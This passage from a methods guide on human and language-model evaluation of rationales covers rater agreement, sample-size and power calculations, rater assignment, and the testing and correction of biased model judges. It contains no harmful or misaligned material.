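| | Reasoning covers the key steps | Spearman | 0.416 |
| Es and colleagues | Which answer the page supports better | Percentage | about 95% |
| | Which answer addresses the question better | Percentage | about 90% |

The criterion probably explains some of the variation in agreement. Raters can often point to the sentence in which a rationale criticises the other argument, but whether a viewpoint seems new to them depends on what they already had in mind. Elaraby and colleagues also attribute the low agreement on novelty to how hard it is to decide what counts as a new viewpoint.

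Agreement also depends on the raters' skill, at least for some criteria. Before judging contrast and novelty, workers had to pass a test on 10 rationales whose expected labels the researchers had chosen. When Elaraby and colleagues tried the same task with workers who had not taken the test but had good records on the platform, alpha was only 0.17 for contrast and 0.18 for novelty. Testing the workers raised agreement a lot for contrast but only slightly for novelty.

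Raters also tend to agree more when the two texts in a pair differ more. In a trial of the persuasiveness task, workers agreed perfectly on five pairs in which the rationales differed greatly in length and detail, but alpha was 0.55 on five pairs of similar length. WikiEval had an extreme contrast by design. Its pages covered events from 2022 onwards, after the model's training data ended, so the answer written without the page could contain little that the page supported. Sousa and colleagues instead deliberately included many items near the middle of the scale, where raters were most likely to disagree.

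The WikiEval annotators reached 95% agreement, but with the same instructions they could easily agree much less often on two good rationales from similar models. The 95% therefore does not show that people generally find it easy to judge support.

### Careless raters, unclear instructions and different standards

Low agreement can have several causes, and treating the wrong one may do harm. One cause is careless raters, who click through quickly or choose whichever text is longer. Rewording the instructions won't help much with them. Researchers can catch many of these raters with hidden questions that have obvious answers, and remove them under a rule set before seeing the results.

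Careful raters may also have understood the task differently. Suppose a retrieved page states that 7 × 13 = 91, and a model's answer adds that 13 is prime. One rater may mark the addition as supported because it is true, while another marks it as unsupported because the page doesn't mention it. *ragR* (2026) prevents this by instructing annotators to judge support only from the supplied context, so a statement that requires outside knowledge counts as unsupported.

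*MEMERAG* (2025), a benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, used a small pilot to improve its instructions. Three annotators tried the first version on 10 answers. The researchers then added a "Challenging to determine" label and a flow chart, and separated the main verdict from the type of error. They also replaced vague relevance labels, such as "Nice to have", with explicit ones, such as "Adds context to the answer". Agreement on support rose to an AC1 of 0.81. An extra label can raise AC1 by itself, as the tie option does, but the other changes would probably have raised agreement under any measure.

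Sometimes raters understand the instructions and still disagree because they value different things. A teacher may prefer a rationale that defines a prime number, and a mathematician may prefer one that goes straight to the factors. Training both to give the same verdict would raise agreement but hide the difference in what readers prefer. It is better to report results for each group, or to recruit raters who resemble the intended readers.

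Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving each rater some of the same items again, as the study of medical scans did with its readers. Careless raters will often contradict their earlier verdicts, while raters who have a different standard or have misread the instructions will usually repeat theirs. Asking raters for their reasons helps distinguish the last two groups. In the persuasiveness comparisons, workers had to write one or two sentences about each choice.

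Sousa and colleagues attribute the low correlation for faithfulness to the subjectivity of the judgement, but the figures for answer correctness suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Most questions called for a yes or no, and the annotators could see the right answer, yet their scores correlated at only 0.673. If they had used only 0 and 1 and had each marked a fifth of the answers wrong, this correlation would mean that they disagreed on about one answer in ten. Differences in taste can hardly explain such disagreements. Some may have come from mistakes, and others from the rubric, which allowed a score of 0.5 for an ambiguous but defensible answer.

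Removing raters can also change what a study measures. Elaraby and colleagues used a test to select workers who applied the researchers' definitions of contrast and novelty. That is sensible for a question with a fixed definition, such as whether a rationale criticises the other argument. If researchers selected raters this way for persuasiveness, they would mostly learn what persuades people who think like them.

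### Agreement on a wrong verdict

Suppose several people who know little mathematics compare "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" with the argument that dividing 3⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 27. If the theorem behind the second argument impresses them all, they will all choose it, even though the remainder it gives is wrong. Agreement will then be 100% although every verdict on validity is wrong.

The rate of agreement between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so raters who agree on 90 of 100 items can be at most 95% accurate on average. But they could both be wrong on all 90, which would make their average accuracy 5%.

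If the proof judges in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues made mistakes independently, their level of agreement would imply an error rate of only about 5%, and they would be unlikely to make the same mistake together. Independence is a reasonable assumption for slips such as misreading a digit, but not for errors caused by a liking for fluent text, which pushes all the raters towards the same rationale.

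It can even make worse raters agree more. Suppose the more fluent rationale is also the valid one in 80 of 100 pairs, while in the other 20 the clumsier rationale is valid. Raters who choose only by fluency agree on every pair and are right 80% of the time. Raters who check the reasoning but make independent mistakes in 10% of pairs are right 90% of the time, yet they agree on only

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

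of the pairs. A researcher who chose between these groups by agreement would pick the wrong one.

Labels can be wrong even when reported agreement is high. Ispas and colleagues used a dataset in which students had marked 400 answers as correct or incorrect, with 92.42% agreement. They found enough errors that they reviewed every label. Some answers labelled "correct" contained completely different information from the reference answer. A few of these errors may have arisen when someone prepared the data.

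The objection is weaker when a study measures only what readers like, because then there is no correct verdict for them to miss.

Studies of validity can test for shared mistakes by including pairs in which the polished rationale contains a planted error and the plain one is sound. Researchers should also have an expert check a random sample of the items on which raters agreed. Many studies review only the disagreements, so an error that both raters made stays in the data. Es and colleagues, for example, reviewed only disagreements, which their annotators settled by discussion. If an expert checks 50 agreed verdicts and finds no errors, the error rate among all agreed verdicts could still be as high as about 6%. Adding raters from the same pool would not help, since they would probably make the same mistakes.

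## How many raters and how many items

Although extra raters do not help with shared mistakes, they can average out the mistakes that people make separately. How many raters and items a study needs depends on which of these questions it has to answer:

- How many ratings does one item need before the verdict on it is dependable?
- How many items does a comparison of two systems need?
- How many different people must take part before the result holds for others?

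A teacher choosing between two explanations of why 91 is not prime needs a dependable verdict on that one pair, so the teacher should buy many ratings of it. A developer with the same budget who is choosing between two models can tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as the average is right, and should usually buy one rating each of many pairs.

### Ratings for a dependable verdict on one item

For a single rater, reliability is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between verdicts on the same item. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, and it is written ρ (the Greek letter rho) below. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of *K* ratings:

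reliability = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.39, five ratings give a reliability of 1.95/2.56 ≈ 0.76 and four give only 0.72, so reaching 0.75 takes five ratings. If ρ is 0.20, reaching 0.75 takes 12. A reliability of 0.75 means that if a second panel of the same size judged the same items, its averages would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.75.

| Single-rater reliability | 3 ratings | 5 ratings | 12 ratings |
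|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The formula agrees well with a recent study of drawings by language models. For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) asked crowdworkers how creative each drawing was, and chose 12 raters per drawing after a pilot. Krippendorff's alpha for individual raters was 0.25, and the average of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, the same value the formula gives. The match may be partly luck, since alpha and the intraclass correlation are different statistics. The same people judged whether each drawing showed something recognisable, with an alpha of 0.40. By the formula, six ratings would have been enough to reach 0.80 on that question.

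Elaraby and colleagues collected three votes per pair from workers who compared rationales for persuasiveness. The workers' agreement had an alpha of 0.56, so the three votes combined would have a reliability of about 0.79. With the alpha of 0.31 reported for novelty, the combined reliability would be only 0.57.

The value of ρ can be low even when the raters are careful. If two systems write almost equally good rationales for every question, the pairs barely differ and most of the variation will be noise. The formula also counts any bias that raters share, such as a liking for fluent text, as reliability.

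### Majority votes

Many studies take a majority vote instead of an average. Suppose each rater picks the valid rationale 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five raters, the same kind of calculation gives 83.7%. That is a worthwhile improvement on 70%, but reaching 95% takes 15 raters.

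Even this is too optimistic if some items are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 45% of the time on the other half, perhaps because the harder items contain a tempting false argument. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but taking a majority vote hardly improves it.

| Raters | Right 70% of the time on every item | Right 95% of the time on half, 45% on the rest |
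|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 67% |

Majority voting had little to correct on the easy items, and when raters are usually wrong, as on the hard items, their majority vote is wrong more often than any one of them. Researchers who know only the raters' average accuracy therefore cannot work out how much a majority vote will improve it. They need some items with known answers, including difficult ones.

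A majority vote also discards the margin, so 3 votes to 2 and 5 votes to 0 both count as one win. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, point out that two comments can both be labelled "toxic" even though one divided the raters much more evenly. Publishing the individual verdicts requires no extra ratings and lets readers see which wins were close.

### The habit of using three raters

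*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual three to five labels per item to a 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues on labelling data to train models. A model trained on many examples can tolerate some wrong labels, so the 2008 paper gives no particular reason to expect three raters to be enough for an evaluation.

Ku and colleagues tested the number of raters before settling on three for computer-generated images. In their pilot, 10 people rated 15 images by the model Midjourney. The mean score stayed near 0.70 however many raters they included, while alpha fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. They concluded that the score became slightly less reliable as more people took part, and chose three for efficiency.

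The conclusion does not follow, because alpha measures how well individual raters agree, not how reliable their average is. Adding raters should therefore not change alpha much in either direction. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.88 when alpha is 0.70, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.95 when alpha is 0.64. The steady mean is not informative either, because an average over 15 images can stay the same while the scores of individual images change.

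Three raters would still have been a reasonable choice if the pilot had been typical, but agreement was lower in the full study. With 197 images per model for this task, alpha was 0.51 for Midjourney and 0.34 for DALL-E 3, so three ratings give reliabilities of about 0.76 and 0.61. A pilot with 15 items from one system can easily overstate the agreement in the main study.

### Items for a dependable comparison

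A study's overall result can be dependable even when individual verdicts are unreliable. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in translations from 13 sources, all but one of them machine translation systems. Rankings of the sources based on two raters' marks for a single English-Chinese document had an average correlation of only 0.29. Over all the documents that both had rated, the correlation was 0.85.

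To plan a comparison of two systems, researchers have to decide how small an advantage they want to be able to detect. Suppose system A would win a share *w* of decisive pairs in the long run. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of decisive pairs needed is approximately

n = [1.96 × ½ + 0.842 × √(w(1 − w))]² / (w − ½)²

The term with 1.96 sets the bar high enough that evenly matched systems would clear it only 5% of the time. The term with 0.842 adds enough pairs for a real advantage to clear it 80% of the time. For a win rate of 60%,

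n = [0.98 + 0.842 × 0.490]² / 0.1² ≈ 194

Ties do not count towards this total, so if 35% of pairs tie, the study needs 194/0.65, or about 300 pairs.

| True win rate among decisive pairs | Decisive pairs | All pairs, if 35% tie |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 72 |
| 60% | 194 | about 300 |
| 55% | 783 | about 1,200 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 7,500 |

Halving the advantage to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The comparison that ended in 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses had 65 decisive pairs, which gave it little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. System A needed at least 41 wins, or 63% of the decisive pairs, for a significant result. If its true win rate was 60%, any significant result in its favor from a study of that size would have exaggerated its advantage.

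### More items or more ratings per item

These numbers assume one verdict per item. With a budget of 300 verdicts, researchers could instead collect three on each of 100 items or five on each of 60. We can compare these designs by ignoring ties and scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0. With a win rate of 60%, the variance of a single verdict is σ² = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A share ρ of this variance comes from the items, since system A does better on some questions than on others. Averaging over *N* items divides that part by *N*, however many people judge each item. The rest varies from one verdict to the next, so averaging divides it by *NK*, the total number of verdicts. The variance of the win rate is therefore

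ρσ²/N + (1 − ρ)σ²/(NK) = [σ²/(NK)] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The standard error is its square root. With ρ = 0.3, the three designs compare as follows.

| Items | Ratings per item | Standard error of the win rate | Reliability of the average verdict on an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.042 | 0.68 |

For a fixed number of verdicts, collecting one per item gives the most precise win rate whenever ρ is above zero, but the least dependable verdict on each item. The 300 verdicts on 60 items carry only as much information about the win rate as 300/2.2 ≈ 136 independent verdicts.

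Adding ratings per item also helps only up to a point. With 100 items, even an unlimited number of raters could not bring the standard error below √(0.3 × 0.24/100) ≈ 0.027, about the same as with 300 items rated once each.

This result depends on treating the items as a sample from a larger set of questions. If a publisher only wants to know which system did better on the 60 solutions it is about to print, the first term of the variance disappears because there are no other questions to generalise to. Five ratings of each solution are then a good use of 300 verdicts.

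It also assumes that a new item costs nothing beyond its ratings. In practice, someone may have to write the question, check the reference answer and obtain the two rationales. If this costs *cᵢ* per item and each rating costs *cᵣ*, the total is N(cᵢ + Kcᵣ). The number of ratings per item that minimises the variance for a given total is

K = √[(cᵢ/cᵣ) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

rounded to a nearby whole number. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives about 1.5 if an item costs as much as a rating, 3.1 if it costs four times as much, and 4.8 if it costs ten times as much.

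If an item costs $4 and a rating costs $1, a $700 budget pays for either 140 items rated once, with a standard error of 0.041, or 100 items rated three times, with a standard error of 0.036. Three ratings per item is the better choice here, but it would be wasteful in a study that used thousands of existing questions and paid only for ratings.

### Why some studies recommend far more ratings

Several papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that shifting a fixed budget towards more ratings per item, up to 100, could make a comparison more sensitive.

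They fitted probability distributions to existing human ratings and used them to simulate responses from people, from an ideal model A that answers just as people do, and from a model B whose answers are shifted by a random amount of up to ε on each item. Each item had *K* responses from people and *K* from each model. They then checked how many items and responses per item it took to show that A was better.

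Homan and colleagues conclude that extra responses per item help more when models are scored by mean absolute error, and that extra items help more when they are scored by "item-wise wins". Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the people's mean response. Item-wise wins is the share of items on which model A's mean is closer to the people's mean than model B's is. No one in the simulation compares two texts and picks the better one.

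Their explanation is that a win is a yes/no decision. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins, and it still wins if another sample of raters changes its error to 0.11, so extra ratings would have added little. Mean absolute error changes with every small shift in an item's score, and extra ratings make it more stable.

The difference between the two measures is clearest when model B is much worse than A. With ε = 0.2 and ratings of toxic comments, mean absolute error detected the gap between the models with 500 responses (50 on each of 10 items), while wins needed 1,250 (5 on each of 250 items). Across seven datasets, the best number of responses per item was lower for wins in five and the same in two. But with ε = 0.1, 100 responses per item, the most listed for any dataset, worked best for both measures in six of the seven datasets. The rule that wins need more items rather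 than more raters therefore does not hold when the models are close.

The measures help explain why collecting so many responses helped. Suppose people's average rating of a comment is 4, model A's average response is also 4, and model B's is 5. Individual responses are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 3. With one response from each source, A's expected error is 3.39 and B's is 3.48, because the noise is much larger than the difference between the models. With 25 responses from each, the expected errors fall to 0.68 and 1.10. The extra responses reduce the noise and also widen the gap between the models' expected errors from 0.09 to 0.42.

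By contrast, the expected value of a win rate averaged over human verdicts does not depend on how many ratings each pair has. If people prefer system A's rationale 60% of the time, the expected win rate is 60% whether each pair has one rating or 100. Extra ratings per pair can only reduce noise, and rating new items instead reduces it more. The recommendation to use dozens of raters therefore applies to studies that measure how closely a model matches human opinion, not to most comparisons of two rationales.

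The data also differ from ratings of rationales. Homan and colleagues simulated responses from ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, hate speech, abuse and misogyny, and from one set of product reviews. People's reasons for disagreeing about whether a tweet is offensive differ from their reasons for disagreeing about a proof. None of the datasets had enough ratings per item to show how opinion on a single item is distributed, so Homan and colleagues assumed a form of the normal distribution.

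*Forest vs Tree* extended the method to responses that fall into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Pandita and colleagues tried totals of 100 to 50,000 responses, with 1 to 500 per item. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models detected the difference with 1,000 responses or fewer, almost always with more than 10 per item. This is encouraging, but researchers must choose a way of scoring before they see the results, and the simulation can guide that choice only for differences of the sizes it included.

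Korn and Welty, who took part in both projects, compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could try the same 50 meals. They recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. That range might matter in a study of rationales, for example one testing whether teachers and mathematicians disagree about the same explanations. Ten or more raters from each group would then be sensible.

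### How many different people

So far, we have treated each verdict as if it came from a different person. In most studies, though, each rater judges many items and brings the same preferences to all of them. A rater who likes short rationales will tend to favour the system that writes shorter ones, and having that rater judge another hundred items will not cancel out the preference.

Write λ (lambda) for the share of variance that comes from such differences between raters, and *m* for the number of verdicts each person gives. If everyone gives the same number, the variance of the win rate becomes

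[σ²/(NK)] × [1 + (K − 1)ρ + (m − 1)λ]

Suppose the share of pairs in which a rater would prefer system A varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then λ is 0.01/0.24, or about 0.04. This is small, but its effect grows with each verdict the same rater gives. The table shows 300 items with one verdict each.

| People | Verdicts per person | Standard error of the win rate |
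|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.104 |

With three people, the standard error more than doubles, and adding items cannot bring it below 0.10/√3 ≈ 0.058. A calculation that treats the 300 verdicts as independent would still give 0.028, which is roughly right for estimating what these three people prefer but too small for estimating what other people would prefer.

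Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with real ratings. They repeatedly resampled existing datasets, randomly changed a fraction of one simulated model's responses, and counted how many ratings it took to detect the change. In some runs they tracked who had rated which items. In others they drew raters separately for each item, as if each item had its own set of raters.

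In the Toxicity dataset, the same raters judged comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues changed 30% of the responses and ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect a difference in accuracy or item-wise wins. When they kept the batches together, they needed 2,500. They tried no numbers of ratings between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

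In DICES, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, all 123 raters judged every conversation for safety. With 20% of responses changed, the simulation needed 2,500 ratings to detect a difference in wins if it ignored who gave each rating, and 5,000 if it took this into account. To detect a difference in accuracy, it needed 25,000 ratings if it ignored who gave them, and even 50,000 were not enough if it took this into account.

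Few public datasets record which rater gave which rating, so this evidence comes from a handful of datasets about safety and toxicity. The size of the effect may well differ for rationales, but the direction should be the same, because one person's verdicts are likely to resemble each other in any task that involves taste. Researchers can at least publish an anonymous identifier for each rater so that others can repeat the calculation.

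### Sharing out the work

It matters which raters judge which items, as well as how many raters there are. Riley and colleagues studied this with nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments, most of them single sentences. Each document was rated by three professional translators from a pool of seven for English-German and six for English-Chinese. Riley and colleagues drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many small studies with the same design, and checked whether the studies agreed.

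The "stable ranking probability" measures agreement between repeats of a study. A repeat counts as stable only if it preserves the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original study, whether or not the differences are significant again. For example, if the original study found system A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the repeat must also put A above B and C above D.

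Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater produced the largest improvement. For English-German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without that rule. If a strict rater receives most of one system's output, that system will look worse than it is, but when the same rater judges every system on the same input, the strictness affects them all.

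When a study has three or more systems, or when raters score each rationale separately, one person should judge all the systems' rationales for a given question. This matters less when a study compares only two systems side by side, because each rater already sees both systems' work.

Riley and colleagues also compared rating *n* documents once each with rating *n*/2 documents twice each. Rating more documents once was consistently more stable, as the variance formula predicts for averaged scores. However, their raters were professionals who knew the task well, and no translation had more than three ratings. The researchers warn that the advice may not suit untrained raters.

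Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English-German, but for English-Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training. That seems right, since a ranking can be stable just because the same person always decides, and it may then reflect only that person's taste. They also weakly recommend adjusting each rater's scores to a common mean and spread, which helped most when the study had not followed their other advice.

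### From a pilot to a final plan

Researchers can combine these results into a plan before they collect the main data. The following example compares two systems that write rationales.

1. Decide what the study must detect. Here the researchers want 80% power if one system wins 60% of decisive pairs. They should choose this figure because a smaller advantage would not matter to them, and not because a pilot happened to produce it. A pilot with 40 items and five ratings of each would estimate the win rate only to within about 10 percentage points.

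2. Run the pilot on items like those in the main study, with raters from the same pool. Twenty people could each judge 10 of the 40 items, giving 200 verdicts. The researchers record the tie rate, the time each verdict takes and who gave it, then estimate ρ and λ. Suppose they find 35% ties, ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.04. These estimates are rough, so they should also try less favourable values. With 45% ties, for example, the basic requirement would rise from about 300 pairs to about 350.

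3. Choose the number of ratings per item. If the researchers also need dependable verdicts on individual items, perhaps to select examples for training, the Spearman-Brown formula sets a minimum. With ρ = 0.3, a reliability of 0.75 takes seven ratings. If they need only the win rate, they can use the cost formula. At $4 per item and $1 per rating, it suggests three.

4. Calculate the number of items. Start with the 300 verdicts that the study would need if each came from a different item and a different person, and multiply by the factor for repeated items and raters. With three ratings per item and 10 verdicts per person, this gives

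   300 × [1 + 2 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.04] = 300 × 1.96 = 588 verdicts

   or 196 items. The total cost is 196 × $7 = $1,372. One rating per item would take 408 items and cost $2,040, while four or five ratings would cost within $15 of the chosen design.

5. Recruit the people and assign the items. Rounding up to 200 items gives 600 verdicts, so the study needs 60 people who each judge 10 pairs. A few spare raters allow for those who drop out or fail the hidden test questions. The assignment should be random, and each item's three ratings should come from different people.

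6. Fix the stopping point and the analysis in advance. Researchers who test the result five times during collection, and stop as soon as it is significant, raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. The final analysis should take account of both repeated items and repeated raters, for example by resampling both when calculating the confidence interval.

Answering the original question takes the same number of items even if the budget is too small for this plan. A study with 100 pairs, 35% ties and one independent verdict per pair has 80% power only for win rates of about 67% or more among decisive pairs. Such a study could still report the win rate with a confidence interval.

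## Language models as additional raters

The plan for a full study required 588 human verdicts. A language model can judge the same pairs, and thousands more, quickly and cheaply. In a common design, a model judges every pair of rationales and people judge a random sample. Researchers compare the two sets of verdicts on the sample, then use the model's verdicts for the rest.

Researchers need the human sample to measure both how often the model agrees with people and whether its errors favour one system. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of pairs but wrongly picks system A on all the others overstates A's win rate by 10 points. But a judge that agrees on only 70% still gets the win rate right if its errors split evenly between the systems.

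An agreement rate also needs a baseline. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences 68.34% of the time. The comparisons all involved GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older OpenAI model, and people preferred it in about 76% of them. Always picking that model would therefore have matched human preferences more often than GPT-5.2 did.

Two people should judge at least part of the sample, because a language model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other.

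### Agreement between judges and people

Sousa and colleagues made this comparison in their study of reasoning about pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 198 items as the human annotators, but it read a list of the objects in the picture and their positions, while the annotators looked at the picture itself. The figures are rank correlations.

| Criterion | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and both people's combined score |
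|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.679 |
| Reasoning has support from the picture ("faithfulness") | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.574 |
| Reasoning covers the key steps | 0.416 | 0.551 | 0.643 |

On faithfulness, the judge's scores correlated slightly more strongly with an individual rater's (0.488) than two people's scores did with each other (0.443). Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

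A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, though Sousa and colleagues treat agreement between people as a ceiling for any rater and conclude that the judge has reached it. If each person's score combines a shared opinion with independent noise, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with one person at √0.443 ≈ 0.67. By this estimate, the judge did about as well as one more person would and could still improve considerably.

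Some of the disagreement was systematic. In 56 items, the judge gave the reasoning a low faithfulness score, but people looking at the picture found it reasonable and gave it a high one. The reasoning in these items mentioned an average of 7.7 spatial relations, compared with 10.4 in the reasoning the judge scored highly.

A second judge, GPT-5.6, ranked the nine tested models in much the same order as Claude did but was far stricter. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Claude found poorly supported reasoning in 26% of correct answers, while GPT-5.6 found it in 59%. The ranking is therefore safer to report than either percentage.

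Kawabata and Sugawara compared GPT-4's validity verdicts with their own labels on 100 rationales and found a kappa of 0.62. The uncertainty in that figure depends on how many rationales they and GPT-4 each accepted, which they do not report. If both accepted half, the kappa corresponds to 81% agreement and has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.77. If both accepted a fifth, it corresponds to 88% agreement and the interval is about 0.42 to 0.82. With intervals this wide, GPT-4 may have been a mediocre substitute for their own judgment or a very good one.

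Small samples are even less informative about whether a judge favours one system. The table assumes that the judge and people agree on 80% of the checked pairs.

| Pairs checked by people | 95% interval for agreement | Margin of error for the judge's bias in the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% | ±12 points |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | ±9 points |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | ±6 points |

A judge checked on 50 pairs could show no bias in that sample and still overstate a system's win rate by 10 points.

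### Finding planted errors

Researchers can also test a judge on rationales with known flaws, which avoids relying on human opinion for every verdict. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike took 450 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Human annotators had marked every step in them as correct. The benchmark has three tasks:

- A model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. The judge saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed.
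- The judge saw the whole altered solution and had to find the bad step.
- The researchers deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps, and the judge scored the solution's completeness from 0 to 4.

They also ran the first two tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Caught the bad step when shown it | False alarms on sound steps | Found the exact step in the whole solution | False alarms on sound solutions |
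|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it rejected almost three in ten good ones. Mittal and Arike recommend o4-mini, which had the fewest false alarms on both tasks.

Even o4-mini would be a poor filter for whole solutions if errors were rare. It reported an error in 94.2% of the altered solutions, though not always at the right step, and in 40.4% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, o4-mini would flag about 94 of them along with 364 sound solutions, so only about one in five flagged solutions would contain an error.

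All three judges penalised missing steps too little. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, their average scores were 2.91 to 3.29, compared with a reference score of 2.17. Their scores correlated weakly with the reference scores, at 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. However, the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, not from human raters, and it was given the original solution and the deleted steps when producing them. Some of the deleted steps may also have been easy for a reader to fill in.

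These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task, so newer models or different prompts may do better. Anyone planning to use a judge can still test it the same way, by planting errors in a few hundred sound rationales of the kind they want to study.

### Order, length and repeated votes

Like people, a language model judge can have an order bias. Researchers can cancel it by running each pair in both orders and averaging the two verdicts. If the judge always picks the first text, each system gets one win and one loss, which counts as a tie. An odd number of runs does not cancel the bias completely. Kawabata and Sugawara alternated the order over five votes, so a judge that always picked the first text would have favored one rationale by three votes to two.

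Switching the order does not reduce length bias, because the longer text is still longer when it comes second. Length bias probably explains why Kawabata and Sugawara's larger tournaments, with up to 64 candidates, produced longer winning rationales and a worse verifier. Raising the number of votes per match from 3 to 20 had the same effect.

Repeated votes from one model can average out only the part of its error that changes from vote to vote. Suppose the model chooses a long, invalid rationale over a short, valid one 60% of the time in one match. The majority of five votes will choose the invalid one 68% of the time, and the majority of 21 votes about 83% of the time. Extra votes make the outcome more consistent, but they move it towards whatever the model usually prefers. A bigger tournament also repeats the bias in more rounds, since the winner must win six matches in a field of 64 and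 only two in a field of four.

Votes from different models help if the models make different mistakes. In *C2-Faith*, all three judges caught 79.8% of the bad steps, and at least one judge caught most of the rest. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But if researchers rejected every step that any judge flagged, they would also reject between 30% and 51% of sound steps, depending on how much the judges' false alarms overlap.

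A judge that prefers longer rationales may be biased toward length, or the longer rationales may explain more. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities for recorded speech in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. They had five models compare a concise recording with a richer one that had the same meaning, and the models preferred the richer version at a rate of 0.71, with ties counted as half. When the researchers instead lengthened the concise recording with silence or repetition, the longer version lost more often than it won, so the models were rewarding the richer content and not length alone.

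Human listeners preferred the richer version only 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. The judges gave richness more weight than people did. In their written reasons, the judges rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so reading those reasons would not have revealed the problem.

The same test would work for rationales. Researchers could take "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime", add a sentence that only repeats the conclusion, and have both a judge and people compare the two versions. If the judge picks the padded version much more often than people do, it probably has a length bias.

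### Correcting a judge's win rate

Researchers can use a biased judge if they measure the bias. Suppose a judge gives system A a win rate of 62% on 2,000 pairs, with no ties. On a random 200 of these pairs, the judge gives 61% and people give 55%. The judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points in the sample, so the corrected rate is

62% − (61% − 55%) = 56%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

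p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where *p* is the judge's win rate on *n* pairs, *m* is the number of pairs with human verdicts, *d* is the share of those on which the judge and people disagree, and *b* is the judge's bias. With 20% disagreement, the standard error is

√[0.62 × 0.38/2,000 + (0.20 − 0.06²)/200] ≈ 0.033

The formula treats the 200 pairs as separate from the 2,000. Here they are among the 2,000, so the standard error is slightly lower, at about 0.032.

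The 200 human verdicts alone would give 55% with a standard error of 0.035, so the corrected estimate is only slightly more precise. By the formula, the model's 2,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 25 more human verdicts would. Without the correction, however, system A would seem to be clearly ahead, because the judge's 62% has an apparent standard error of only 0.011. The corrected interval runs from about 50% to 62%, so the systems could be equal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives.

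A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human verdicts. In the example, the best value is about 0.55, which gives a corrected rate of 55.6% with a standard error of 0.029. That is as precise as an estimate from about 295 human verdicts alone.

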